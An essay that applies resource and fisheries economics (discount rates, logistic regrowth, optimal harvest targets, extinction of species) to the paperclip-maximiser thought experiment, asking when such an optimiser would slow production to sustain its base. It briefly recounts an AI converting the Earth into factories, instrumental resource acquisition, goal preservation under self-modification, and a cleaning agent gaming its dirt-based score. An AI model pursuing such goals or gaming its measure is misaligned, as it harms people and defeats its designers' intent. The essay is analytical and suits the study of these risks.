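# When a resource-acquiring optimiser should slow down to sustain its own production

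## The question and the model behind it

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary artificial agent whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2003) introduced the example to the academic literature in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He used it to argue that a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human minds in practically every field, need not share any human motive. In his story, a team of well-meaning programmers mistakenly builds a system whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. The system then turns the Earth, and later growing portions of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

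Bostrom may not have been the first to use the image. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the rationality and AI risk forum LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the idea first, on a mailing list. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a different failure, in which people give the AI a sensible goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary from outside. Both versions pose the same problem here, because how the agent got its goal doesn't affect how fast it should pursue it.

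LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* gives a more exact definition. The agent's utility function (the quantity it tries to maximise) is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One clip that lasts a hundred seconds counts as much as a hundred clips that last one second each. Counting clips in other ways changes when the agent should slow down.

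Such an agent would gather resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, trace the general claim to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to amass resources. This doesn't settle how the agent would use them. It could turn a tonne of steel into paperclips immediately, or into a machine that makes paperclips for decades. In Bostrom's story, the agent makes the longer-term choice and turns the Earth into factories. If it turned the whole planet into paperclips at once, it would have nothing left to make more with and no way to reach the rest of space.

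On any given day, the agent can turn everything it holds into clips as fast as possible, which is liquidation, or it can hold some of it back. The question is when holding back better serves the agent's own objective, which includes no regard for anyone else.

### Four ways to slow down

"Slowing down" can mean four different things, and they have different causes.

An agent may take less than it could from a resource that regrows. Suppose it makes plastic clips from the resin of plantation trees. Felling every tree gives the largest output today and none next year, while a lighter harvest can continue indefinitely.

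The agent may build capacity before it produces clips. In that case it uses the steel to make more machines, and clip output stays near zero for a while even though the agent is working as fast as it can.

Waiting for better conditions is different again, because it can be worthwhile even if the base doesn't grow. If a better furnace will soon produce twice as many clips from each tonne of ore, it is worth leaving the ore in the ground until the furnace arrives.

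Finally, the agent may run below its limit to avoid ruin, either because it does not know exactly where the limit lies or because one bad failure would end production for good.

The first three depend on how fast a unit gains from being left alone compared with how fast the agent's objective discounts it for delay. Caution against ruin also requires probabilities, which the basic model leaves out.

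### The base and the objective

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, set out a model that covers a great deal of this ground. They collected problems of waiting from economics, evolutionary biology, psychology and machine learning, and found that the same structure underlies all of them. An agent holds a stock, which here is its production base, k: feedstock, machines and energy stores, measured as one quantity. The base grows at a rate h(k) that depends on its size, and it shrinks by the output rate, x:

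dk/dt = h(k) − x

If one unit of base makes one clip, x is both the number of clips made and the amount of base used per unit of time. The base stays the same size when x equals h(k) and shrinks when x is larger. For ore in the ground, h(k) is zero, so every clip permanently reduces the base. For machines that build machines, h(k) is the number they build per unit of time minus the number that wear out.

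Treating the base as one quantity simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent can turn machines back into feedstock whenever it likes. *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks* (Clark, Clarke and Munro, 1979) drops that assumption for a fishery, where the owner of a fleet cannot easily turn boats back into money. Except in extreme cases, the long-run target is the same, but the best path towards it can change a good deal. The simple model is therefore more reliable for finding the agent's long-run target than for finding the best path to it.

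The objective adds up output over time, with a weight for each date:

W = ∫ F(x(s)) G(s) ds, from today onwards

F(x) is the value of producing at rate x, and G(s) is the weight on date s, which is 1 today and usually lower later. Tannira and Bettencourt group the reasons for a falling weight into three kinds. The agent may be impatient. It may die, or the reward may perish, before it can collect. Or it may measure its results against a standard that grows, as an investor does under inflation.

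The effective discount rate, ρ, determines when the optimiser should slow down. It is the proportional fall in what one unit of output adds to the objective, per unit of time that the output is delayed, whatever the cause. At 5% a year, a clip made next year adds about 95% as much as a clip made today.

### Moving one unit to a later day

The central rule follows from a small change to a plan that sets how much the agent produces on every date. The agent makes one clip fewer today and leaves that unit in the base.

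The base is then one unit larger than planned. The extra unit brings extra regrowth at the rate h'(k), the marginal growth of the base, and this extra regrowth stays in the base and grows as well. By a later date s the single unit has become

Φ = exp( ∫ h'(k(u)) du ), with the integral running from today to s

units. On that date the agent takes all of them, and the base returns to the size the original plan had for it. Output on every other date is unchanged. The whole effect of the change is one clip lost today and Φ clips gained at s.

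If a clip's value depends only on its date, the agent gains Φ × G(s) − 1. Over a short delay Δ, the unit grows by h'(k) × Δ and its weight falls by ρ × Δ, so the gain is very nearly (h'(k) − ρ) × Δ. Postponing pays when marginal growth exceeds the effective discount rate. When marginal growth is the smaller of the two, the reverse move pays, and the agent should take today a unit that it had meant to leave. No such move can improve the plan further once

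h'(k) = ρ

on every date when the agent is free to shift output either way. In Tannira and Bettencourt's wording, one waits while the growth rate of the reward exceeds the discount rate and acts when the two are equal. They also prove that every feasible change of plan is a combination of such single moves, so a plan that passes this test has no small improvement left in it.

The rule uses marginal growth, the extra regrowth from one more unit. A crowded plantation may add a lot of new wood every year even though one more tree would add nothing to the total. An agent that relied on total regrowth would leave far too many trees standing.

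The rule depends only on the difference between the two rates. A drop of two percentage points in the base's marginal growth rate therefore affects the decision to wait in the same way as a rise of two points in the discount rate. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that an observer who sees only the agent's choices cannot tell slow growth from a high discount rate. An agent that liquidates its base may be impatient, or it may be perfectly patient and hold a base that hardly grows.

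The rule is easiest to see when the agent has only one decision. Suppose a tank fills with resin at a constant rate, the agent can empty it only once, and the discount rate is 5% a year. After five years the amount of resin is growing at 20% a year, after ten years at 10%, and after twenty at 5%. The agent should empty the tank in year 20, because the resin grows faster than the discount rate until then and more slowly afterwards.

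### Linear objectives and diminishing returns

Most paperclip maximisers in the literature have a linear objective, so doubling the number of clips doubles the value. The next clip is worth the same whether the agent has made ten others that day or ten million. If taking one unit is worthwhile, so is taking the next, until the base has shrunk enough to change its marginal growth. The agent therefore takes units either at its maximum rate or not at all.

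Fisheries economists encountered this behaviour in the 1970s. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, give the policy for a manager who maximises discounted profit. When the cost of catching a fish does not depend on how many there are, the target is the stock at which marginal growth equals the discount rate. The manager harvests at the maximum rate when the stock is above the target, harvests nothing when it is below, and harvests only the regrowth when it is at the target. Clark and colleagues call this approach "bang-bang" and point out that it would require the manager to close a badly overfished fishery entirely until the fish have recovered. Munro and Sumaila grant that unease about this is justified.

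The extreme phase ends if marginal growth falls as the base gets larger, as it does in a crowded forest or sea. The agent reaches the target, the size of base where h'(k) equals ρ, and from then on takes exactly the regrowth. A linear clip maximiser that produces at a moderate, steady rate does so because it has reached this target, not because it prefers moderation. If marginal growth is the same at every size, there is no target, and the agent either takes everything now or keeps waiting.

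Diminishing returns change the path. Suppose each further clip made on the same day adds less than the one before. Piling output onto one date then lowers the value of the next unit on that date, and at some point another date becomes the better place for it. Output spreads out over time. The rule still holds, but the effective discount rate now has two parts:

ρ = (rate at which the date weight falls) + η × (growth rate of output)

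The number η measures how strongly returns diminish, and it is zero for a linear objective. The second part accounts for an extra clip being worth less on a day when output is higher. Output rises over time when marginal growth exceeds the rate at which the weight falls, and declines when marginal growth is below that rate. A larger η makes output rise or fall more slowly.

A small case from Tannira and Bettencourt shows how much the two objectives differ. Time runs in steps, and whatever the agent leaves in the base grows by a fixed factor before the next step. For example, two agents each start with a base of 1,000 units and growth of 10% per step. One has a linear objective. The other values output by its logarithm, a standard form of diminishing returns, and its best policy is to take a fixed share of the base at each step.

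| | Each step weighs 95% of the one before | Each step weighs 90% of the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of one unit held for a step | 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 | 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 |
| Linear objective | takes nothing at any step | takes all 1,000 at once |
| Logarithmic objective | takes 5% each step: 50, then 52.25, then 54.6 | takes 10% each step: 100, then 99, then 98 |
| Base after ten steps, logarithmic objective | about 1,553 | about 904 |

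Lowering the weight from 95% to 90% switches the linear agent from saving forever to liquidating immediately, while the logarithmic agent only goes from a slow rise to a slow decline. Saving forever is also odd because each postponement is an improvement, yet an agent that always postpones never makes any clips.

### Present-time and long-run maximisers

Agents differ in how they weigh output at different dates, and two types sit at opposite extremes. A present-time maximiser counts only output now or at the next step. Under the rule, its effective discount rate is infinite, which no marginal growth can match, so it takes as much as it can for as long as anything remains worth taking. Munro and Sumaila report that the economist Anthony Scott described such an agent in 1955, the sole owner of a fishery who cares only about the current season. Scott concluded that this owner would go directly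 to the same depleted state that unrestricted competition among boats produces.

A long-run maximiser has an objective that adds up or compares results over a long or endless time. The agent in LessWrong's definition qualifies because it counts clip-seconds over the lifetime of the universe. For this agent, a unit left in the base is an investment. Scott made the same point about natural resources in general in 1954, when he wrote that conserving them is investment, just as adding to a stock of machines is.

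However, a long-run maximiser with a linear objective will also liquidate its base, just as a present-time maximiser does, if marginal growth is below the effective discount rate at every size of the base. It will do this even though it takes the whole future into account.

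## What is counted, and what decay of the product does to it

An agent with no impatience may still have reason to hurry or delay, because its effective discount rate depends on what it counts. "As many paperclips as possible" fits several objectives, which differ in how they weight clips by the date they are made.

The standard descriptions of the agent differ on what it counts. In Bostrom's, programmers give the system the goal of manufacturing paperclips, which, taken literally, is a goal about production. LessWrong's definition starts with the greatest number of paperclips existing, then restates the goal in terms of how long each clip lasts. Suppose an agent makes a million clips and melts each one a minute later. It has manufactured a million clips and has none left, and the clips existed for a total of about two clip-years (one clip-year is one clip existing for one year).

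### Three counts and their weights

Every clip has the same chance of breaking or rusting away in any year, whatever its age. At a decay rate of 5% a year, 61% of a batch is left after ten years, 8% after fifty and 0.7% after a hundred. If the agent makes a batch at date t and the counting ends at date T, the share that survives to be counted is e^(−δ(T−t)), where δ is the decay rate. The weights below are calculated from these definitions, not taken from the literature.

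The **production count** is the total number of clips made up to T. Each clip adds one to the count when it leaves the machine and nothing afterwards, so it has a weight of 1 regardless of when it is made.

The **end-date count** is the number of clips that exist at T. A clip made at t counts only if it survives to T, so its weight is its probability of surviving, e^(−δ(T−t)).

The **clip-year count** adds up the produced stock over the whole period, so a clip that lasts seven years contributes seven. This is LessWrong's detailed definition with years in place of seconds and a date T in place of the end of the universe. To get the weight, add up the clip's chance of still existing at each later date s:

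∫ e^(−δ(s−t)) ds, from t to T, = (1 − e^(−δ(T−t))) / δ

If clips never decay, the weight is T − t, the time left. An agent that maximises the average number of clips in existence between now and T has the same objective, because the average is clip-years divided by a fixed length of time.

The table shows how each count values a batch of 1,000 clips when counting ends in year 100.

| Batch made in | Production count | End-date count, no decay | End-date count, 5% decay | Clip-years, no decay | Clip-years, 5% decay |
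|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 | 100,000 | 19,865 |
| Year 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 82 | 50,000 | 18,358 |
| Year 99 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 951 | 1,000 | 975 |

These weights fix the effective discount rate. For the production count it is zero. For the end-date count it is −δ: the weight rises by 5% a year if clips decay at 5%, so later is better. For the clip-year count, a year's delay lowers the weight by e^(−δ(T−t)), and dividing by the weight itself gives

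ρ = δ / (e^(δ(T−t)) − 1)

which becomes 1/(T−t) when there is no decay.

### Why durable clips reward haste

For the clip-year count the rate depends on both the time left and the durability of the clips.

| Years left | No decay | 1% decay | 5% decay | 20% decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00% | 0.58% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| 50 | 2.00% | 1.54% | 0.45% | under 0.001% |
| 20 | 5.00% | 4.52% | 2.91% | 0.37% |
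| 10 | 10.00% | 9.51% | 7.71% | 3.13% |

The more durable the clips, the more the agent gains by making them early. People hurry to eat fruit they have already picked because it spoils, but the agent is choosing when to make the clips.

Making a clip a year later moves its whole life a year later, and the agent loses only the part of that life that now falls after T. A permanent clip lasts past T, so with a century to go the agent loses one year out of a hundred, or 1%. A clip that decays at 5% a year lasts twenty years on average, and very few such clips made a century before T would still exist at T. If the agent delays making one by a year, it loses, on average, about two and a half days out of nearly twenty years.

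The result doesn't depend on a constant decay rate. If every clip lasted exactly twenty years and then fell apart, delaying production until twenty years before T would not reduce the final count. From then on, the discount rate would be the same as for permanent clips.

The product's durability can therefore change whether the optimiser should use its base now or let it grow. Suppose a plantation has a marginal growth rate of 0.5% a year and a century remaining. If clips are permanent, a clip-year maximiser's effective discount rate is 1%, which is higher than the growth rate, so it should fell trees now. If clips decay at 5% a year, the discount rate falls to 0.03% and it should wait.

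If T is very distant, the reward for making clips sooner is tiny, even if the clips are permanent. With ten billion years left, it is one part in ten billion per year. The clip-year maximiser should still use ore at once, because ore doesn't grow and even a tiny reward is enough to favour haste.

Counting at the end date reverses the advice on ore. With a discount rate of −5%, the agent should leave the ore in the ground for as long as its machines can still process all of it before T, even if the base shrinks a little by itself. If resin spoils at 3% a year and clips decay at 5%, the agent should store the resin and make the clips late. If the resin spoils at 8%, the agent should make the clips now, because the material lasts longer as clips.

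### Holding a stock of something that decays

An agent that wants many clips to exist at the same time has to replace the ones it loses. The produced stock N grows by output and shrinks by decay:

dN/dt = x − δN

Suppose the agent produces at a steady rate q. While the stock is small, output exceeds losses and the stock grows. As it grows, losses rise with it, until the two are equal at

N = q / δ

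If an agent makes 50 clips a year and 5% of its stock decays each year, the stock stays constant at 1,000, where the agent loses 50 clips a year and makes 50. The average clip lasts 1/δ years, where δ is the decay rate, so here it lasts twenty years, and the constant stock equals yearly output times average life. An agent that starts with no clips reaches half of that stock in about fourteen years and 95% of it in about sixty.

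An agent that liquidates a base of 1,000 units has 1,000 clips today, 607 after ten years, 368 after twenty and 82 after fifty. It would have to make about 148,000 clips today to have 1,000 left in year 100. An agent that makes 1,000 today and replaces losses as they occur has 1,000 clips throughout the century and makes only 6,000 in total. Maintaining a large stock of a decaying product therefore requires continuing output, which requires a lasting base.

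Not every agent wants a lasting stock, however. The end-date maximiser values only the clips that exist at T, so it needs a base that survives only until shortly before then. The clip-year maximiser values clips in every year but places no value on steadiness. Far from the end date, a clip adds about twenty clip-years whenever it is made, so 1,000 clips made at once are worth as much as 50 a year for twenty years. This maximiser favours steady output only when the base regrows fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. The production maximiser places no value on the stock.

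### Durability and repair as an alternative to output

Because the stock is output q divided by the decay rate δ, halving decay raises it as much as doubling output does. An agent with output of 50 clips a year and 5% decay can raise its stock from 1,000 clips to 2,000 by making 100 a year or by cutting decay to 2.5%. A percentage cut in decay raises the stock more than an equal percentage rise in output. Cutting decay by 20% raises the stock by 25%, while raising output by 20% raises it by 20%.

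Doubling output raises the stock to 1,500 clips in about fourteen years, while halving decay takes about twenty-eight. But doubling output uses 100 units of base a year instead of 50. If the agent halves decay and only wants to keep its 1,000 clips, it can cut output to 25 a year. A maximiser would want more than 1,000, so it would compare the value of turning the saved base into clips now with the value of leaving it to grow.

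More durable clips usually take more base to make. Suppose a coating halves decay from 5% to 2.5% a year, which doubles a clip's life, but raises the base needed per clip by half, from 1 unit to 1.5. Fifty units a year then make only 33 clips instead of 50, but in the long run they sustain a stock of 1,333 clips instead of 1,000. A more durable design sustains a larger long-run stock whenever it lengthens a clip's life by a larger factor than it raises the base needed to make one.

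The end-date maximiser should coat its clips until about sixteen years before the end date, T. After that, most uncoated clips will last until T, so the agent does better by making more of them. The clip-year maximiser should stop coating earlier, about forty-four years before T, because clip-years after T don't count. A production maximiser should never coat its clips, because it counts only the number made, which coating reduces.

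Repair works the same way. At 5% decay, 50 of 1,000 clips fail each year. If the agent can mend a failed clip with 0.2 units of base, it can keep the stock at 1,000 with 10 units a year instead of the 50 needed to replace the failed clips. The other 40 units can stay in the base. A factory that has switched to repair might look from outside as if it had nearly stopped, even though the agent has as many clips as before.

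### Puzzles about lifetime and number

People who discuss the paperclip maximiser online have devised puzzles that test these definitions. One is whether a single clip that lasts 10,000 years is better than 10,000 clips that each last one year.

A production maximiser prefers the 10,000 clips, by 10,000 to 1. A clip-year maximiser is indifferent, since both options come to 10,000 clip-years. The end-date maximiser's preference depends on when the clips are made. If the agent makes all 10,000 together, that option leaves more clips at T if T falls within the first year, and the single clip does better if T falls later, up to year 10,000. If the agent makes them one after another, a year apart, exactly one clip exists at every moment under either option, so the end-date maximiser has no preference.

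A related puzzle compares a hundred clips that last a hundred years each with a single clip that lasts 100,000 years. The clip-year maximiser prefers the single clip, by 100,000 clip-years to 10,000, if T is at least 100,000 years away. If T is only a century away, the hundred clips give 10,000 clip-years and the single clip gives 100, because the agent's objective doesn't count the years after T.

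A fixed quantity of metal can make N clips or N + 1 slightly smaller ones. An agent that counts mass doesn't care which. Without decay, an agent that counts clips should make the smallest object that still qualifies as a paperclip. If thinner wire rusts faster, an agent that maximises the stock of clips may do better to stop at a larger size. Halving the metal in each clip doubles the number made, but if it also halves their life, the long-run stock stays the same. The production maximiser is unaffected by how long clips last, so it can always use the thinnest wire that qualifies.

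### Melting clips down

A production maximiser treats finished clips as raw material. Each clip counts once, when it is made, so the agent can then melt it and make another from the same metal. Suppose the agent has metal for 1,000 clips, melts the whole stock once a year and loses 1% of the metal each time. Over a century it makes about 63,000 clips, though no more than 1,000 ever exist at once. A clip-year maximiser with the same metal makes 1,000 clips and then only repairs them.

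Russell and Norvig (1995), in the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same behaviour in a cleaning agent. If the agent is scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. They propose measuring how clean the floor is instead, though they concede that this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. Similarly, a counter at the factory gate can easily record how many clips are produced, but finding out how many still exist requires a census. It is therefore easy to make a production count the agent's objective by mistake.

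Any of these agents, not only production maximisers, would melt one clip to make two smaller ones if the smaller clips last as well and the work is quick. Melting clips for a longer project may also be worthwhile. Suppose counting ends in 100 years, and the agent can melt part of its stock now to build a starship that will make new clips in another system in year 60. The table shows how many new clips the ship must deliver per clip melted for the project to be worthwhile.

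| | No decay | 5% decay |
|---|---|---|
| Production count | any number above zero | any number above zero |
| End-date count | more than 1 | more than 0.05 |
| Clip-year count | more than 2.5 | more than 1.15 |

With no decay, the clip-year maximiser loses 100 clip-years for each clip it melts and gains only 40 for each new one, so it needs two and a half new clips per melted clip to break even. If clips decay at 5% a year, it needs only a little over one, because the melted clip would probably have decayed long before year 100. When clips decay, the end-date maximiser will even trade 20 clips today for one in year 60, because only 0.7% of today's clips will last to year 100, compared with 13.5% of the new ones.

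### Whether the goal is underdefined

One objection is that these puzzles have no answers because the paperclip maximiser's goal is underdefined. People can argue about whether a long life is better than many short ones because they share intuitions about human lives, but nobody has intuitions about whether a paperclip maximiser should prefer longer-lasting paperclips or more of them.

This is correct about the phrase "as many paperclips as possible", because no further fact about paperclips determines which count it means. Some people reply that human goals may be just as underdefined, and that the puzzles resemble real ones in ethics, such as whether a population of fixed size should consist of immortals or of successive generations. They do, but the resemblance doesn't help us choose a count for the agent. A clip-year maximiser is indifferent between one lasting clip and a succession of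 replacements because its objective adds up clip-years, and that gives no one a reason to be indifferent between immortals and generations.

But the objection is weaker than it seems, because an agent's count comes from its makers' specification or from training, not from intuitions. Once the agent has a count, that count determines the weights. The agent is also unlikely to drift to another count. LessWrong argues that a self-modifying paperclip maximiser would keep its goal because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips, and the same reasoning applies here. A clip-year maximiser that began to count production would melt its stock every year and collect fewer clip-years.

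The choice of count sometimes has little effect on the timing of output. If clips are permanent and the end date is far away, the effective discount rate is zero or close to zero under all three counts. With 5% decay and a century left, the production and clip-year counts give rates of zero and 0.03%, while the end-date count gives −5%. The choice matters most when clips decay and the agent cares about one date, when the end is near, or when the agent can recycle its product.

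An end-date maximiser needs a date, and one way to avoid choosing it is to count the clips that exist once the universe has settled into a state in which their number hardly changes. This works if the agent can store clips where they never decay, and the agent should then try to get as many as possible into storage. If clips decay at any rate above zero and the base eventually runs out, the final number is zero whatever the agent does, so every plan is equally good even though the goal is well defined.

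## Harvesting a base that regrows

The plantation in the earlier examples regrows, but how fast it regrows depends on how many trees are standing. Biologists usually describe such a base with the logistic model:

h(k) = r k (1 − k/K)

K is the largest base the land can carry, and r is the rate at which a very small base grows when it has all the light and room it needs. Suppose K is 1,000 tonnes of wood, r is 20% a year, and one tonne of wood makes one tonne of clips. With 100 tonnes standing, the plantation adds 18 tonnes a year. With 500 tonnes it adds 50. With 900 tonnes it adds only 18, because the trees crowd each other, and at 1,000 tonnes it adds nothing.

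Growth peaks where one more tonne adds nothing to it. The marginal growth of the base is

h'(k) = r (1 − 2k/K)

and this reaches zero at K/2, or 500 tonnes. The growth there, rK/4, is the maximum sustainable yield: 50 tonnes a year, the most the agent can take indefinitely.

An agent that leaves all 1,000 tonnes standing gets no sustainable output, and has to cut the base below that level before it can get any.

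### The best size of base

The central rule sets marginal growth equal to the effective discount rate, ρ. With logistic growth, this gives a target of

k* = (K/2) × (1 − ρ/r)

An agent that doesn't discount and compares plans by their long-run yearly output keeps a stock of 500 tonnes and harvests 50 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, it keeps 375 tonnes and harvests about 47 a year. At 10%, it keeps 250 and harvests 37.5. At 20% or more, the target stock is zero, so it harvests the whole plantation.

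The share of the full base that the agent keeps depends only on the ratio of ρ to r. At a discount rate of 5%, the agent keeps 37.5% of this plantation, but it would cut down all of a forest whose trees grow at 4% a year at best, however large it is.

The table gives the present value of each plan, in tonnes of clips made today, for an agent that starts with the full 1,000 tonnes. The agent cuts the base down to the chosen size k at once and then harvests the regrowth forever, so the value is 1,000 − k + h(k)/ρ.

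| Base held | Yearly output | Present value at 5% | Present value at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (liquidation) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 125 | 21.9 | 1,313 | 984 |
| 250 | 37.5 | 1,500 | 938 |
| 375 | 46.9 | 1,563 | 859 |
| 500 | 50 | 1,500 | 750 |
| 625 | 46.9 | 1,313 | 609 |

At a 5% discount rate, cutting the base from 500 tonnes to 375 is worthwhile, because the agent gets 125 tonnes now and reduces its yearly harvest by only about 3 tonnes, a loss worth 62.5 tonnes today. Cutting another 125 tonnes would reduce the yearly harvest by over 9 more tonnes, a loss worth 187.5 tonnes today, so the agent stops at 375.

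The target can also lie above the level of maximum yield. An agent that counts the clips existing at a distant date, when clips decay at 5% a year, has an effective discount rate of −5%, and the formula then gives a target of 625 tonnes. A base of that size yields the same 47 tonnes a year as a base of 375, but the agent can turn the whole base into clips just before the count, so the extra 250 tonnes of trees add to its final total. That total is the stock of clips that its yearly output sustains, h(k)/δ, plus the base itself. It comes to about 1,563 tonnes with a base of 625, compared with 1,500 with a base of 500 and 1,313 with a base of 375.

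This is the only case so far in which the optimiser gives up sustainable output to keep a larger base. The agent still fells 375 tonnes immediately. When the plantation is full, one more tonne of wood reduces yearly growth by 0.2 tonnes, so wood left standing loses value faster than clips decay.

### The fastest way to the target

With a linear objective, the agent should reach its target as quickly as it can. Suppose it inherits a plantation already cut down to 100 tonnes and has a discount rate of 5%. If it fells everything now, it gets 100 tonnes. If it cuts nothing until the base reaches 375 tonnes, in about eight and a half years, the steady output from then on is worth 615 tonnes today.

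The agent does worse if it compromises by taking half the regrowth during the recovery. It then has some output every year, but the recovery takes nearly seventeen years and the whole plan is worth about 577.

Norway followed something like the first policy. After its spring-spawning herring collapsed in the early 1970s, the country imposed a harvest moratorium that lasted twenty years. Per Sandberg of the Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries later checked the ban on catching small herring against the rule for the best stock and judged it a sound investment that required a lot of patience.

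The same policy looks reckless when the base starts above its target size. Suppose the agent starts with the full plantation and its machines can handle at most 100 tonnes a year. It runs them at full capacity, twice the maximum sustainable yield, for a little over ten years. When the base reaches 375 tonnes, it cuts output to 47 tonnes a year and keeps it there. During those ten years, an observer could not distinguish it from an agent that was liquidating the plantation. Observed output is therefore poor evidence of whether an optimiser will eventually slow down, unless the observer also knows the size of the base and the agent's target.

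### When a sole owner destroys the base

The mathematician Colin Clark argued in two 1973 articles, *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* and *The Economics of Overexploitation*, that an owner with no rivals could rationally wipe out a slow-growing population. A 1962 study of Pacific halibut by James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner had concluded that a private sole owner would never push a fish stock below the level of maximum yield, however high the owner's discount rate. The formula above also contradicts that conclusion.

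Harvesting a population to extinction is optimal only if the discount rate is high enough compared with the population's ability to grow and the last animals are still worth catching. The second condition means that the price must exceed the cost of harvesting a unit even as the stock falls to zero (Sinn, 1982, *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*).

How high the discount rate ρ must be depends on the cost of harvesting. If a tonne costs the same to collect whether the base is abundant or scarce, the first condition is that ρ exceeds r, as in the plantation. Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* quotes a stricter version from Clark's second article, in which extinction follows whenever the discount rate is more than twice the maximum reproductive potential.

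A factor of two can arise when a thicker base is cheaper to harvest, because each tonne left standing then adds regrowth and also lowers the cost of everything the agent collects later. The regrowth is worth at most r. If the unit cost falls linearly as the base grows, and the last tonne is still worth taking, the cost saving is also worth at most r. No base is then worth keeping at a discount rate above 2r, and between r and 2r the answer depends on how steeply costs rise as the base thins.

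Clark's example was the blue whale, and Struben's simulation of the case uses a maximum reproductive potential of about 10% a year. At that rate, a logistic population that would number 100 whales without hunting yields a net 2.5 whales a year when it is kept at 50. If costs are ignored, a company that kills all 50 and invests the money at 5% earns the price of 2.5 whales a year, so it does equally well either way. Its best plan is to keep 25 whales, which yield nearly 1.9 a year, while the money from killing them would earn the price of only 1.25. At 10% interest, that money would earn the price of 2.5 whales a year, and the company would do best to kill every whale.

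In *Aspects of Species Extinction*, Fisher (1987) reached the same result for a public manager, with no private owner or competing boats. Extinction can be efficient when the species, even at very low numbers, grows more slowly than capital in the rest of the economy.

The comparison with other capital also applies to a paperclip maximiser, which has no bank but may have another base to invest in. If it can turn wood into machines that multiply at 8% a year, getting a tonne of wood a year late means losing a year of that growth, however patient its objective is. It should then clear any forest whose r is below 8%.

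Fisher also showed that the best size of stock is larger when the standing stock is useful in itself, though this doesn't rule out extinction. Wild plants, for instance, are a store of genes. Wheat in the American Northwest loses its resistance to rust within about five years, and breeders have to go back to wild varieties for new strains. The maximiser would count only benefits that lead to more clips. If every standing tonne of trees saved it 0.02 tonnes a year elsewhere, say by sheltering its machines from the wind, the effect would be the same as lowering the discount rate by two percentage points, and the 5% agent would hold 425 tonnes instead of 375.

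### Harvesting costs that rise as the base thins

Clark's second condition often fails because the last members of a population, such as the last fish in an ocean, are hard to find. Suppose the plantation's trees are scattered over rough country, and collecting a tonne when k tonnes are standing uses up energy and machine time worth 50/k tonnes of clips. That is 5% of the harvest in a full forest and half of it when 100 tonnes are standing. At 50 tonnes, the agent uses up as much as it gains.

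| Effective discount rate | Target with no harvesting cost | Target with cost 50/k |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 525 |
| 5% | 375 | 415 |
| 10% | 250 | 315 |
| 20% | 0 | 171 |
| 50% | 0 | 78 |
| Infinite | 0 | 50 |

The agent with a 20% discount rate, which would otherwise liquidate the stock, now keeps 171 tonnes. Even an agent that maximises only immediate profit leaves the last 50 tonnes, because they aren't worth collecting. Scott recognised in 1955 that unrestricted competition stops at the same point. *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources* recounts that Clark added the opposite extreme in his 1976 textbook, *Mathematical Bioeconomics*, where he showed that the largest sustainable yield, in fish or in profit, corresponds to a discount rate of zero.

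Sinn and the economist Vernon Smith disagreed about whether costs rise this way. Smith had concluded in 1977 that extinction is the best outcome for any species that grows slowly enough. Sinn traced this conclusion to an assumption about labour. In Smith's model, doubling both the fishermen and the fish exactly doubles the catch, and each additional fisherman catches less than the one before. A small enough crew can therefore fish at a profit however few fish remain. Sinn argued that a fisherman's catch should depend on the density of fish, not on how many others are fishing. With that change, the cost of catching a fish rises without limit as the stock disappears, so there is always a stock level below which nobody should fish.

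Sinn makes an exception to this result for animals that gather in schools or herds, such as the Peruvian anchovy, which may be as easy to catch at the end as at the beginning. A planted forest is more like the anchovy than the whale, because an agent that knows where each tree stands and has a road to it spends about as much to harvest the last tonne as the first. Harvesting costs would therefore do little to save the base.

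In 2007, Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton returned to the argument in *The Economics of Overexploitation Revisited*. Using evidence from actual fisheries, they claimed that the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the maximum yield, and that extinction is no threat even at high discount rates. The most profitable stock can be that large, but in the plantation a 5% agent's target exceeds 500 tonnes only if harvesting costs are more than three times those in the table.

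Clark and other co-authors replied in 2010 with a sharper test. It assumes that the catch is proportional to E^α × k^β, where E is the fishing effort, k is the density of fish, and α and β measure how strongly the catch responds to each. Driving the stock to extinction is never optimal if α and β add up to more than 1, but if they add up to 1 or less, it is optimal under some combination of prices, costs and discount rates. For one of the fisheries in the 2007 article, the challengers' own estimates added up to exactly 1. The test also explains why Smith and Sinn disagreed, since Smith's assumptions make the sum 1 and Sinn's make it larger. On this evidence, costs protect many bases, but an agent would have to measure α and β for its own base before relying on costs to protect it.

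### A minimum viable size

In the logistic model, the stock can recover from any cut that leaves some of it standing. If the agent mistakenly fells all but one tonne and then stops, it will have 375 tonnes again in about 32 years. Many real populations can't recover like this, because below some minimum viable size, deaths outnumber births even if nobody harvests.

Give the plantation a minimum viable size of 100 tonnes by changing its growth to

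h(k) = r (k − 100)(1 − k/K)

and take harvesting costs out again. A base of 110 tonnes now recovers if the agent leaves it alone, though it needs about 22 years to reach the new 5% target of 425. A base of 90 tonnes dies out in about twelve years whatever the agent does. Twenty tonnes, or 2% of the full plantation, separate a delay from a permanent loss.

A minimum viable size also removes the protection that harvesting costs gave. A present-time maximiser facing the costs in the table stops at 50 tonnes, which is already below that size, so the remaining trees die unharvested. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, treated extinction in open-access fisheries as depending only on whether the minimum viable population is larger than the smallest one that anyone can profitably exploit.

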